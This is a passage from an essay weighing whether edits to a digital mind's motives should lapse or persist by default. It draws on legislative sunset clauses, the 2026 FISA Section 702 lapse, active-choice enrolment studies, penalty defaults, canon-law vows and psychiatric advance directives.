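Better information helps only if legislators use it. Gersen mentions an employer tax credit that Congress extended despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992 and a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004. Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm, but acknowledges that the evidence is anecdotal.

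Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, is more critical, arguing that sunset clauses harm the political process and lack the benefits their supporters claim. Kysar doubts that they tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The disagreement is hard to settle from the record because legislatures choose which laws will expire. They may put end dates on their most doubtful or contested laws, which would be scrutinized differently even without an end date.

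Texas has the longest detailed record of regular reviews. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes a system that dates from 1977. An agency's governing law sets a date on which the agency ends unless the legislature continues it, usually for another twelve years. The agency first evaluates itself. The commission's staff then investigate, starting with whether Texas still needs the agency, and publish a report. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, hears testimony and makes recommendations, and the full legislature decides.

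Texas's Sunset Advisory Commission had carried out 603 reviews by September 2025. After these reviews, the state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (about 7 per cent of reviews) and abolished another 54 but transferred or merged their functions (about 9 per cent), according to the commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The abolition rate is somewhat higher among agencies at risk of abolition, because the law exempts a few of those under review, such as river authorities.

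Reviews far more often led to changes. Since 2001 the legislature has passed 80 per cent of the Sunset Advisory Commission's recommendations for new legislation. The commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007) records that lawmakers continued fourteen agencies that year, abolished one, and abolished another while transferring its functions. The legislature can also postpone a decision, as it did when it gave the Office of State-Federal Relations only two more years so that the commission could keep evaluating it.

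The commission estimates that it has saved $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar it received. It has an incentive to report a high figure, and the estimate doesn't show how much ordinary oversight would have saved without an expiry date. About half of the other states adopted sunset reviews from 1976 onwards, but Gersen reports that enthusiasm faded quickly because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little.

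The Texas record suggests that reviewers should be able to adjust an edit as well as keep or revert it. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* gives another reason to allow adjustment. It models renewal votes and finds that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply after a lapse, rather than on the merits of the temporary policy.

An edit could survive for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that life with the translator's old craving is worth −4 units a month, life with the edit is worth −1, and life with a milder edit would be worth 2. If she can only keep the edit or let it lapse, she will keep it, even though life with it is worse than neutral and the milder edit would be better. Her prompt reaffirmation would show an observer that she dreads her old motives, but not that the edit is good.

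Gersen also warns that people behave differently under a temporary law. If Congress suspended a tax for two years, investors would crowd their sales into those years, making the policy look more effective than a permanent one. If a temporary rule required costly changes, firms might wait for it to expire, making it look less effective. Legislators could then renew the wrong laws. The translator's trial could mislead her in the same way if she used the calm to rush through every anonymous job she had been avoiding.

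### When the renewer holds the power

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. This lets the holder of the emergency powers decide whether to keep them. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents of both parties renewed it every year for more than four decades.

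Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 Donald Trump vetoed a resolution to end an emergency at the Mexican border, and Congress failed to override him. Because a president can easily keep an emergency in force, the law's formal expiry default works much like a persistence default in practice.

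The concern about routine renewal applies strongly to edits that make a mind want to keep them, because the edited mind is then in the president's position, but only weakly to edits that leave its judgement alone. If the translator gains only a calmer life from the edit, which is what she wanted, her interest in renewing it is a reason to renew it.

A long run of renewals can't establish whether a reviewer is judging the edits or approving everything. Suppose nine edits in ten are good. A perfect reviewer would reaffirm all of the first ten about 35 per cent of the time, and a reviewer who approved everything would always do so. A better test would be to include an edit already known to be bad and see whether the reviewer rejects it.

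### Too many expiries at once

Expiring laws take up time that a legislature needs for other work. According to Gersen, they significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs in 1992. Texas limits the problem by spreading out its reviews. Its sunset commission has 134 entities to review by 2037, in six batches of 10 to 34.

Idaho's entire regulatory code lapsed each year unless the legislature passed a bill to extend it, and legislators normally extended all of it together. In 2019 the two chambers disagreed over their control of the rules, and the session ended in April without an extension. About 8,200 pages of regulations were due to lapse on 1 July. Governor Brad Little told agencies to choose which rules to keep, republish those as temporary rules, and drop the rest. By the end of the year, state officials counted three-quarters of the rules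 as cut or simplified.

"Simplified" can cover very small changes, so that figure may overstate how much the rules changed. Still, the accident probably led to closer scrutiny of individual rules than the annual bill had. The annual expiry was meant to give legislators control, but the agencies did most of the review, in under three months. A mass expiry can prompt a real review, but it may leave the decisions to whoever can act quickly.

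A mind with many edits would face the same difficulty. If the translator had 24 edits and needed three days to consider each, a single review of all of them would take 72 days. She would be tempted to reaffirm them together, as Idaho's legislators did. Suppose nine edits each add 2 units a month and one more takes away 6. The bundle adds 12 units a month, so she would keep it, although dropping the bad edit would raise the total to 18.

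Unlike legislators, a digital mind could make temporary copies of itself and have each one study a single edit. But if the edits interacted, judging each one separately would not show which combination was best. A reduced desire for recognition, for example, might be harmless alone but leave the mind listless when combined with greater patience. Ten edits can be kept or dropped in 1,024 combinations.

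### Bargaining against a deadline

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Critics objected that this also collected Americans' messages without a warrant. The law was due to expire on 20 April 2026. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that Republican leaders failed to pass first a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one that President Trump had demanded, before Congress extended the law to 30 April.

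On 29 April the House voted 235–191 for a three-year extension, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026). House leaders had attached an unrelated permanent ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve. The Senate majority leader had warned that the ban would kill the bill, and the Senate rejected it, as Fox News' *Trump signs stopgap FISA extension after Senate blocks long-term renewal* reports. The next day Congress extended the law again, to 12 June. CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) calls such extensions "a regular ritual for the Hill".

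The second extension did not produce an agreement either. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, describes a failed House vote in June amid a dispute over who should run the intelligence agencies. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump for tying renewal to a voting bill that he couldn't pass. The law lapsed for the first time at the end of 12 June.

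People used the surveillance law's expiry deadline to make unrelated demands, and those who could accept a lapse had more leverage. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported on 20 November that Senator Ron Wyden, who wants major reforms to the law, had never felt so close to getting them. Supporters of renewal wanted a vote before the newly elected Congress arrived. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill because the incoming majority would probably change the law.

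Expiry is a weak threat when a lapse would be intolerable, because the reviewer will renew almost anything and others can attach their own demands to the renewal. In 2009 the Texas legislature failed to pass the bill continuing the Department of Transportation, and the Texas Comptroller recalls that lawmakers held a short special session to keep the department running. A similar situation arose in 2017.

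For edits, bargaining power would mainly belong to whoever controls the tools for reaffirming or reverting them. On the earlier figures, a good edit is worth 2 units a month for 100 months, so a company that controlled reaffirmation could ask the translator for almost 200 units on day eighty-nine. Making edits persist by default wouldn't protect her from a company that controlled reversion, because it could charge nearly 300 units to remove an edit that made her worse off by 3 units a month. She can avoid both problems by holding the tools herself or by fixing the price before the trial begins. Requiring a separate review for each edit would also stop a seller from attaching an unrelated change to the renewal.

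As with legislation, there can be a struggle over timing. If the translator can move the review, she might schedule it for a calm week, or for just before a prize ceremony that would revive her doubts. When two versions of her must agree, the one that prefers the default outcome can wait. Under expiry, a saved copy that wants the old motives back has this advantage, and it could demand a weaker edit in return for agreeing.

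### Damage from a lapse

Madison expected the sudden loss of a law to cause chaos, but surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. An abrupt stop might have been disruptive, since the government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, and that a transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire. According to Sledge, that gives the agencies until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. Without a new law, they will then generally need a separate court order for each target.

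Some commentators thought communications companies might resist instructions issued before the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the transition clause preserves the companies' protection from lawsuits, and that in 2008 a court upheld similar instructions issued under an earlier law that had expired.

Texas also makes expiry less abrupt by letting an abolished agency continue its business for up to a year. In 2025, legislators declined to pass a bill continuing the Texas Lottery Commission, and it ended on 1 September. Texans could still buy tickets because legislators had already moved the lottery to another department and given it a new expiry date in 2029.

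An edit could wind down in a similar way, with the translator's old craving returning over nine months instead of overnight. She would have time to finish a book and warn her friends, and she could still reaffirm the edit if she had missed the deadline. If she had a 15 per cent chance of acting at each monthly opportunity, an edit she wanted would have only a 15 per cent chance of surviving a single review. Nine more monthly chances would raise that to about 80 per cent, provided she kept wanting the edit as it faded.

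The drawback is that a bad edit also fades slowly. If it harms her by 3 units a month at first and fades evenly, it would do about 13.5 units more harm than if it ended suddenly. If seven edits in ten are good, the wind-down gains roughly 90 units on average from the good edits it rescues and loses about 4 from the bad ones that linger. An edit that might make her dangerous or suicidal should end at once, regardless of these figures.

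Some effects may persist after a law or edit lapses. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) proposes temporary law as a kind of nudge, alongside default rules that steer people while leaving them free to choose. A temporary law could work this way if people kept habits they formed under it. If a digital mind kept habits it formed under an edit that later lapsed, they would soften the loss of a good edit but prolong the harm of a bad one.

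A lapse could damage a mind more than a legislature in one respect. The members of Congress who supported Section 702 still supported it after it lapsed, and five months later they were working to bring it back. The translator might not ask for her edit back, because the lapse would have restored her old motives.

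## Forced choices, graduated terms and other combined designs

If nobody acts, a mind can permanently lose a good edit that lapses by default, or keep a bad one for years because it persists by default. A designer who wants to avoid both outcomes can try to make inaction rarer or less harmful. Employers, courts, legislatures and the Catholic Church already do this with people.

### Requiring an answer

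Under active choice, the translator has to say on day ninety whether she wants to keep the edit. Some of the best evidence for such a rule comes from a large American financial firm that adopted one unintentionally, which Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009). Until November 1997, new employees had thirty days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the retirement savings plan. The firm then switched to a telephone system, and new employees stayed out of the plan unless they phoned.

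Three months after starting work, 69 per cent of the employees who had to return the form were in the plan, compared with 41 per cent of those who had to ring. The telephone group took thirty months to reach 69 per cent. The two groups were hired in different years rather than chosen at random, and the firm changed other features of the plan when it switched enrolment methods. Carroll and colleagues think those changes made the plan more attractive for the telephone group, in which case the true effect of the form was larger.

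The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half, so the form mostly brought forward decisions that people would have made anyway. With an edit, deciding earlier could change the decision itself, because by month thirty the translator may no longer want her old motives back. The deadline doesn't seem to have made people careless. Employees who had to choose within a month picked, on average, much the same saving rate as others chose over thirty months, and their choices were no more erratic.

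A reminder alone may do much less than a message that requires the translator to answer. Carroll and colleagues tested the effect of a reminder by sending a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees of another company who had not joined its plan. Of the 123 who replied, four (3.3 per cent) joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7 per cent of those who didn't reply. With so few people replying, the study could have missed a modest effect.

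### When a forced choice beats a default

A forced decision may come at a bad moment, and Carroll and colleagues built a model to weigh that cost against the cost of delay. In each period, a worker faces a random cost c of changing her saving rate. Each period at an unsuitable default also loses her L = κ(s − d)², where s is the rate that suits her, d is the default and κ sets the scale. She acts once c falls below a cut-off, c*. Her expected total loss, φ, satisfies

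φ = E(c | c < c*) · P(c < c*) + (L + φ) · P(c > c*)

which rearranges to

φ = E(c | c < c*) + L · P(c > c*) / P(c < c*)

Her total cost is the cost of acting at the time she acts, plus L for every period she has waited. If she has to decide at once, her total is only the average cost of acting, E(c).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trouble of reverting varies evenly between 0.25 and 1.75 units from month to month, and that the translator reverts only when it falls below 0.4. She then has a one in ten chance of reverting each month, so she waits nine months on average, and reverting takes about 0.33 units of trouble when she does it. If the unwanted edit does her 0.1 units of harm a month, the harm and trouble add up to about 1.2 units on average, compared with 1 if she decided at once.

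Waiting for an easy month can be sensible, but the workers in the model wait too long because they give extra weight to the present. If this bias is strong enough, a forced choice is always best. If the bias is somewhat weaker, a forced choice is best only when workers' needs differ widely. Otherwise a default in the middle of the range does better, because it suits nearly everyone without any effort on their part.

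A single mind doesn't vary as a group of workers does, but on day 0 it may not know what it will want on day 90. Carroll and colleagues note that their results also hold when whoever sets the default can only estimate a worker's needs, and the translator can likewise only estimate her later self's needs. Active choice therefore suits edits whose value she can't predict, provided she tends to procrastinate. A designed mind that never procrastinates would gain little from it.

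The model also assumes that the workers know their own interests better than the planner does. Carroll and colleagues think this is roughly true of how much to save but not of how to invest it, so they would ask people for a saving rate and give them a default fund. Decisions about an edit can be divided in the same way. The translator can say whether she prefers her calmer life, although a forced choice is no help if the edit itself has made her want to keep it. She may be unable to tell whether the edit is slowly harming her memory, and she would do better to leave that to a technical check.

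### A mind that still does not answer

Active choice needs a rule for people who don't respond. At the financial firm, about 5 per cent of employees never returned the form, and the firm treated this as a refusal but didn't advertise the rule. Few people fell under this default because the form came in a packet with others that the law required, and the personnel department followed up with anyone who forgot it.

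Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Active Choice, Implicit Defaults, and the Incentive to Choose*, studied a harsher rule that required employees to choose between home delivery of their prescriptions and collection from a pharmacy. Those who didn't choose could still collect their medicines but lost the insurance subsidy. Of the employees, 42 per cent chose delivery, 39 per cent chose collection and 19 per cent made no choice. When home delivery had simply been on offer, only 6 per cent had taken it up. People with the least to gain from the subsidy were more likely not to choose, so some of them probably didn't choose because they had little at stake.

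If only 5 per cent of minds don't answer the forced choice, the default applied to them matters little. In the option-value model, a trial of the milder edit would be worth 133 units if the edit expires by default and about 136 if it persists. If 19 per cent don't answer, the values are about 113 and 123.

Those figures are for accidental silence, but a mind may also ignore a direct question because of the edit. Suppose seven edits in ten are good, 5 per cent of minds with a good edit fail to answer, and 60 per cent of minds with a bad one fail to answer because it has made them listless. About 84 per cent of the silent minds would then have a bad edit. Keeping the milder edit would leave a silent mind about 2.2 units a month worse off on average, even though the edit was worth adopting before anyone asked the question.

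Cutting the translator off from her work until she replied would punish her for what might be an effect of the edit, and pausing her would leave her unable to reply. It would be better to repeat the question, then interrupt her other tasks, and after a week restore her old motives and ask again. She could then answer if the edit had made her listless. If the edit was harmless and she had just been busy, she would go without it for a few days. For an edit with no known effect on drive, the designer could leave the edit in place instead.

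### Defaults that penalise silence

When a contract has a gap, a court usually fills it with whatever the parties would probably have agreed to. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that courts should sometimes choose a term that at least one party would not want, so that this party has to speak up to avoid it. They called this a penalty default. One of their examples is from American sales law, where a court can supply a reasonable price if a contract omits one but will generally not enforce a contract that omits the quantity. The buyer and seller therefore have a strong reason to write down the quantity, which they know and the court doesn't.

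Another example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft for replacement. The court held that the carrier did not have to pay for lost profits it could not have foreseen. Under this rule, a miller with a lot to lose has a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

Contract scholars disagree about penalty defaults. In a 2006 exchange, Eric Posner claimed that contract law contains none, while Maskin, in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, considered separately whether theory gives any reason to have them. Ayres replied that they exist and should. For edits, the useful question is whether the threat of a lapse would bring out information that a reviewer could use.

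The edited translator knows what the trial was like and may want to keep the edit, so an expiry default could require her to give reasons more specific than "I feel better." She might have to name two things that had improved, show some work from before and after the edit, and say what she had lost. This would take her little effort if the edit had gone well, and it would give a saved copy or a friend something to check.

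Reasons for keeping an edit have limited value when the edit may have shaped them, and requiring them would end some good edits whose benefits are hard to put into words. The requirement is worth having only if someone outside the edit's influence reads the reasons and can reject them.

The company that sold the edit is probably a better target, because it may know how many earlier buyers reverted and what went wrong. A rule could make every edit lapse, with a full refund, unless the company gave the translator this information before day ninety. She would need a way to renew without the company's cooperation, or she would lose a good edit if the company withheld the information.

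### Terms that lengthen

A person who joins a Catholic religious order takes on a new way of life in stages. The Code of Canon Law describes the first stage, the novitiate, as a time when novices experience the order's life and "form their mind and heart in its spirit", while the order tests their intention and suitability. Temporary vows follow, and then perpetual ones.

| Stage | Length | What happens at the end | Leaving early |
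|---|---|---|---|
| Novitiate | One to two years | Temporary vows if the order finds the novice suitable, otherwise dismissal | Free at any time |
| Temporary vows | Three to six years (canon 655), or nine at most with extensions | The member asks to continue and the order agrees, or the member departs | With permission, for a grave cause |
| Perpetual vows | For life | No fixed end | With permission, for the gravest causes |

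Temporary vows expire at the end of their term, so a member who does nothing has to leave. Once a member has lived the life for several years and taken perpetual vows, doing nothing means staying. The nine-year limit also prevents an order from keeping someone in temporary vows indefinitely through routine renewals, which is how national emergencies persist. The Vatican's rules for secular institutes, another form of consecrated life, similarly require at least two years of probation followed by a temporary bond of at least five years.

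Several rules of canon law would be useful for edits. Members of a religious order hand over the administration of their property before their first vows, but if the order requires them to give it up completely, they do so only just before perpetual vows. The translator could similarly put off selling her business or breaking with old friends until her last review. Someone who leaves legitimately after the novitiate can return without repeating it, and the translator could likewise reinstall a lapsed edit without another full trial.

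The rule for changing orders is even closer to reversion. A member in perpetual vows who moves to another order spends at least three years on probation there, while their rights and duties in the old order are suspended. If they decline to make new vows, or the new order refuses to accept them as a member, they return to the old order. The earlier commitment stays available until the new one is final, much as a record of the translator's old motives would.

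An edit's terms might be ninety days, one year and five years, after which it persists. If the translator has a nine in ten chance of attending to each review, an edit she wants has a 73 per cent chance of surviving all three. Annual reviews after the first ninety days would bring the total to seven over the same period and reduce that chance to 48 per cent. Longer terms also give her time for work such as the dictionary.

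A religious order trains its members while it assesses whether the life suits them. Awiti (2017) explains that training continues after the first vows so that members gain the maturity they need for a permanent commitment. The people who judge their suitability have already committed themselves to the same life. A member who asks for perpetual vows after six years may have found the right life or may have absorbed the order's outlook, and the request alone would not show which. Longer terms likewise give an edit more time to shape the mind that reviews it. It would therefore make sense for the translator to return briefly to her old motives at each review, at least for edits that affect her values. Vows also bind conduct, whereas an edit changes what a mind wants to do, so an order can relax a rule for a member more easily than an engineer can adjust a motive.

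### Deadlines during incapacity

A psychiatric advance directive is a document in which a person states, while competent, what treatment she would want if she became too ill to decide. *Advance directive for psychiatric issues* (2008) reported that 25 American states had laws on these directives, and that in ten states the directives expired after two to five years. Michael Ford, a lawyer at a federal centre for health care ethics, objected that a patient might not notice that her directive had expired, and so lose her say in her treatment when she could no longer write a new one.

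Under the Texas Civil Practice & Remedies Code's *Persons Who May Execute Declaration for Mental Health Treatment; Period of Validity* (1997), a declaration expires after three years, but if the person is incapacitated on that date, it stays in force until she recovers. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Validity of advance directive for mental health care, reaffirmation, modification, revocation* (2023) sets no expiry date of its own but likewise suspends any date the person chose. By contrast, Wyoming Statutes' *Duration of Psychiatric Advance Directive* (2021) limits a directive to two years, renewable by reaffirmation, and makes no exception for incapacity.

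If a designer applied the Texas rule to the edit, the edit would stay until the translator could judge it again. That works if an unrelated fault took her offline on day eighty-eight. It fails badly if the edit itself impaired her, because she might never recover while she had it, and suspending the expiry would then make a harmful edit permanent.

A directive, though, records a competent person's wishes for a time when she is not competent, so its closest counterpart in a trial is the instruction the translator wrote on day 0, not the edit. If she wrote "return me to my old motives if I can't decide", that instruction should remain in force for as long as she is incapacitated, whatever happens to the edit. Canon law likewise protects the person by barring a religious order from dismissing someone who becomes insane during temporary vows, even though that person can't make new ones.

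The equivalent rule for an edit could therefore depend on what incapacitated the translator. If the cause is clearly unrelated to the edit, the deadline is extended until she has recovered and had a few weeks to think. If the edit might be the cause, she returns to her old motives for the time being and decides when she is able to. If she recovers soon afterwards, the edit was probably the cause.

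Somebody other than the edited mind has to decide whether it is incapacitated. Under the Texas Civil Practice & Remedies Code's *Form of Declaration for Mental Health Treatment*, a court decides, while in New Jersey the responsible mental health professional does. Cancelling the instruction is harder to regulate. Eighteen of the 25 states allowed only a competent patient to revoke a directive. Srebnik and Kim recommend standards of capacity for making, using and revoking directives, but found the standard for revocation difficult to set. If it is too high, the translator can't change a plan she has sensibly outgrown, and if it is too low, the edit may lead her to cancel the instruction meant to protect her.

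### Reversion triggered by behaviour

An expiry date is a poor way to catch an edit that goes wrong in its second week. Srebnik and Kim suggest that a patient might choose their own conditions for when a directive takes effect, and the translator could likewise choose conditions for reversing her edit. These might include going ten days without replying to any client, talking of harming herself, or trying to delete the record of her old motives.

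Canon law treats plain facts and matters of judgement differently when dismissing members of religious orders. Marrying, or staying away without permission for twelve months, brings automatic dismissal, although a superior still has to gather the evidence and declare it. For habitual neglect of duties or stubborn disobedience, the superior must first give two warnings at least fifteen days apart and hear the member's defence. Lesser faults are enough to dismiss someone in temporary vows. A trial period could copy this, with immediate reversion for an attempt to destroy the record, warnings for neglected work, and stricter limits during the first term than afterwards.

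Triggers produce false alarms, which add up quickly. If one trigger has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each day, it will interrupt about 9 per cent of good edits in ninety days. Ten such triggers, if independent, would interrupt about 59 per cent. A trial should therefore have few triggers, and each should lead to a temporary return to the old motives and a review before any final verdict. A reviewer could find, for example, that the translator had also gone quiet for ten days during one book before the edit.

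A mind that wants to keep its edit can also learn to avoid the triggers, for example by sending every client a one-line reply. Triggers work best against damage that the mind doesn't want to hide, and add little protection against an edit that leaves it capable, cheerful and determined to keep the change.

### Two reviewers who must agree

At the end of temporary vows, the member has to ask to continue and the superior has to approve. A trial could likewise let an edit continue only if the edited translator and a second reviewer both wanted it.

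The earlier figures for the milder edit show when adding a second reviewer is worthwhile. Good edits contribute 140 units on average and bad ones take away 90. Assume that both reviewers always answer, and that the edited mind wants to keep every good edit. Let x be the share of bad edits it approves. If it decides alone, the trial is worth 140 − 90x. If a second reviewer must also approve, and she approves 80 per cent of good edits and rejects 80 per cent of the bad ones the mind approves, the trial is worth 112 − 18x. Adding her is an improvement if the mind approves more than about 39 per cent of bad edits. Below that, her rejections of good edits lose more value than her rejections of bad ones save.

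Whoever decides on the edit also needs to be independent. This rules out a seller, and it rules out a saved copy that would have to stop running if it approved the edit. The translator after reversion is a better choice, because she will go on existing whatever she decides.

Two reviewers can also deadlock. Canon law allows a superior who doubts a novice's suitability to extend the probation, but by no more than six months. A trial could similarly allow one extension when the reviewers disagree, after which the edit would lapse if they still disagreed. They could use the extra time to collect evidence on the disputed point, or to test a weaker version of the edit that both might accept.

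### Trying the edit on a copy

The translator could keep her own motives and give the edit to a copy. Lorrey's 1998 contest among copies was an ambitious version of this. Testing one edit would need only two copies, one edited and one not, doing the same work for ninety days. At ten times normal speed, this would take nine calendar days. The unedited copy would help separate the effects of the edit from those of being a copy in an unfamiliar place.

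This avoids some problems that no default can solve. The original never has to undo the edit, since she can decline to install it if it turns out to be disastrous, and her judgement stays free of its influence. But she would be relying on a report, as a saved copy does when it reviews an edit. The copies would also lack her real clients and friends unless those people agreed to deal with three translators.

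The serious objection is that the copies are minds too. If the translator has interests that deserve protection, a copy with the same memories and feelings presumably does too. In a passage that Badger quoted, Bailey said his own plan faced a formidable obstacle, because two identities exist before the judgement and only one remains afterwards.

The translator's consent before the copying doesn't settle this. Each copy will remember agreeing to stop after ninety days, but the edited one may have come to love its calmer life, and the unedited one may want to go on living. Stopping them would be a far greater loss than letting an edit lapse. If nobody has planned for the end of the test, the default determines whether each copy keeps running, not just whether an edit stays in place.

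A fair test would guarantee the copies a future before it began. They could continue as separate people, and the edited one could choose whether to return to its old motives. This would require computing power and money for as long as they lived, and the translator would have to share her name and savings with them. Few edits would justify this. It is usually better for the translator to first try a weaker version of the edit herself, with a reliable way to reverse it. Copies make more sense when an edit might destroy the ability to reverse it, but then the copy faces the danger, so somebody should first ask whether the edit is worth testing.

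### Matching designs to edits

Some edits need more than one of these designs. For example, an edit that requires lasting commitment but might also lead the mind to approve it should have successively longer terms, with an independent reviewer for each. The table assumes that reversion works. If it doesn't, the precautions have to come before the edit is installed.

| Kind of edit | Design | Reason |
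|---|---|---|
| Small and well understood | Persistence default with a standing right to undo | She would probably have adopted it outright, so a missed review does little harm and frequent reviews would waste her attention. |
| Worth only a trial | Active choice, with expiry if she doesn't answer and easy reinstallation | She would have refused the edit as a permanent change, so only a decision informed by the trial should make it last. |
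| Likely to make the mind passive | Expiry that needs no help from her, plus a few triggers such as unanswered messages | A listless mind won't revert the edit or answer a question about it, and a deadline suspended for incapacity might never arrive. |
| Likely to win its own approval | Expiry unless an independent reviewer also agrees, after a trial of a weaker version | The edited mind would reaffirm a bad edit as readily as a good one, and would give sincere reasons for doing so. |
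| Dependent on lasting commitment | Terms of increasing length, then persistence | Early reviews catch obvious mistakes, and longer terms let her begin the work and friendships that give the edit its value. |
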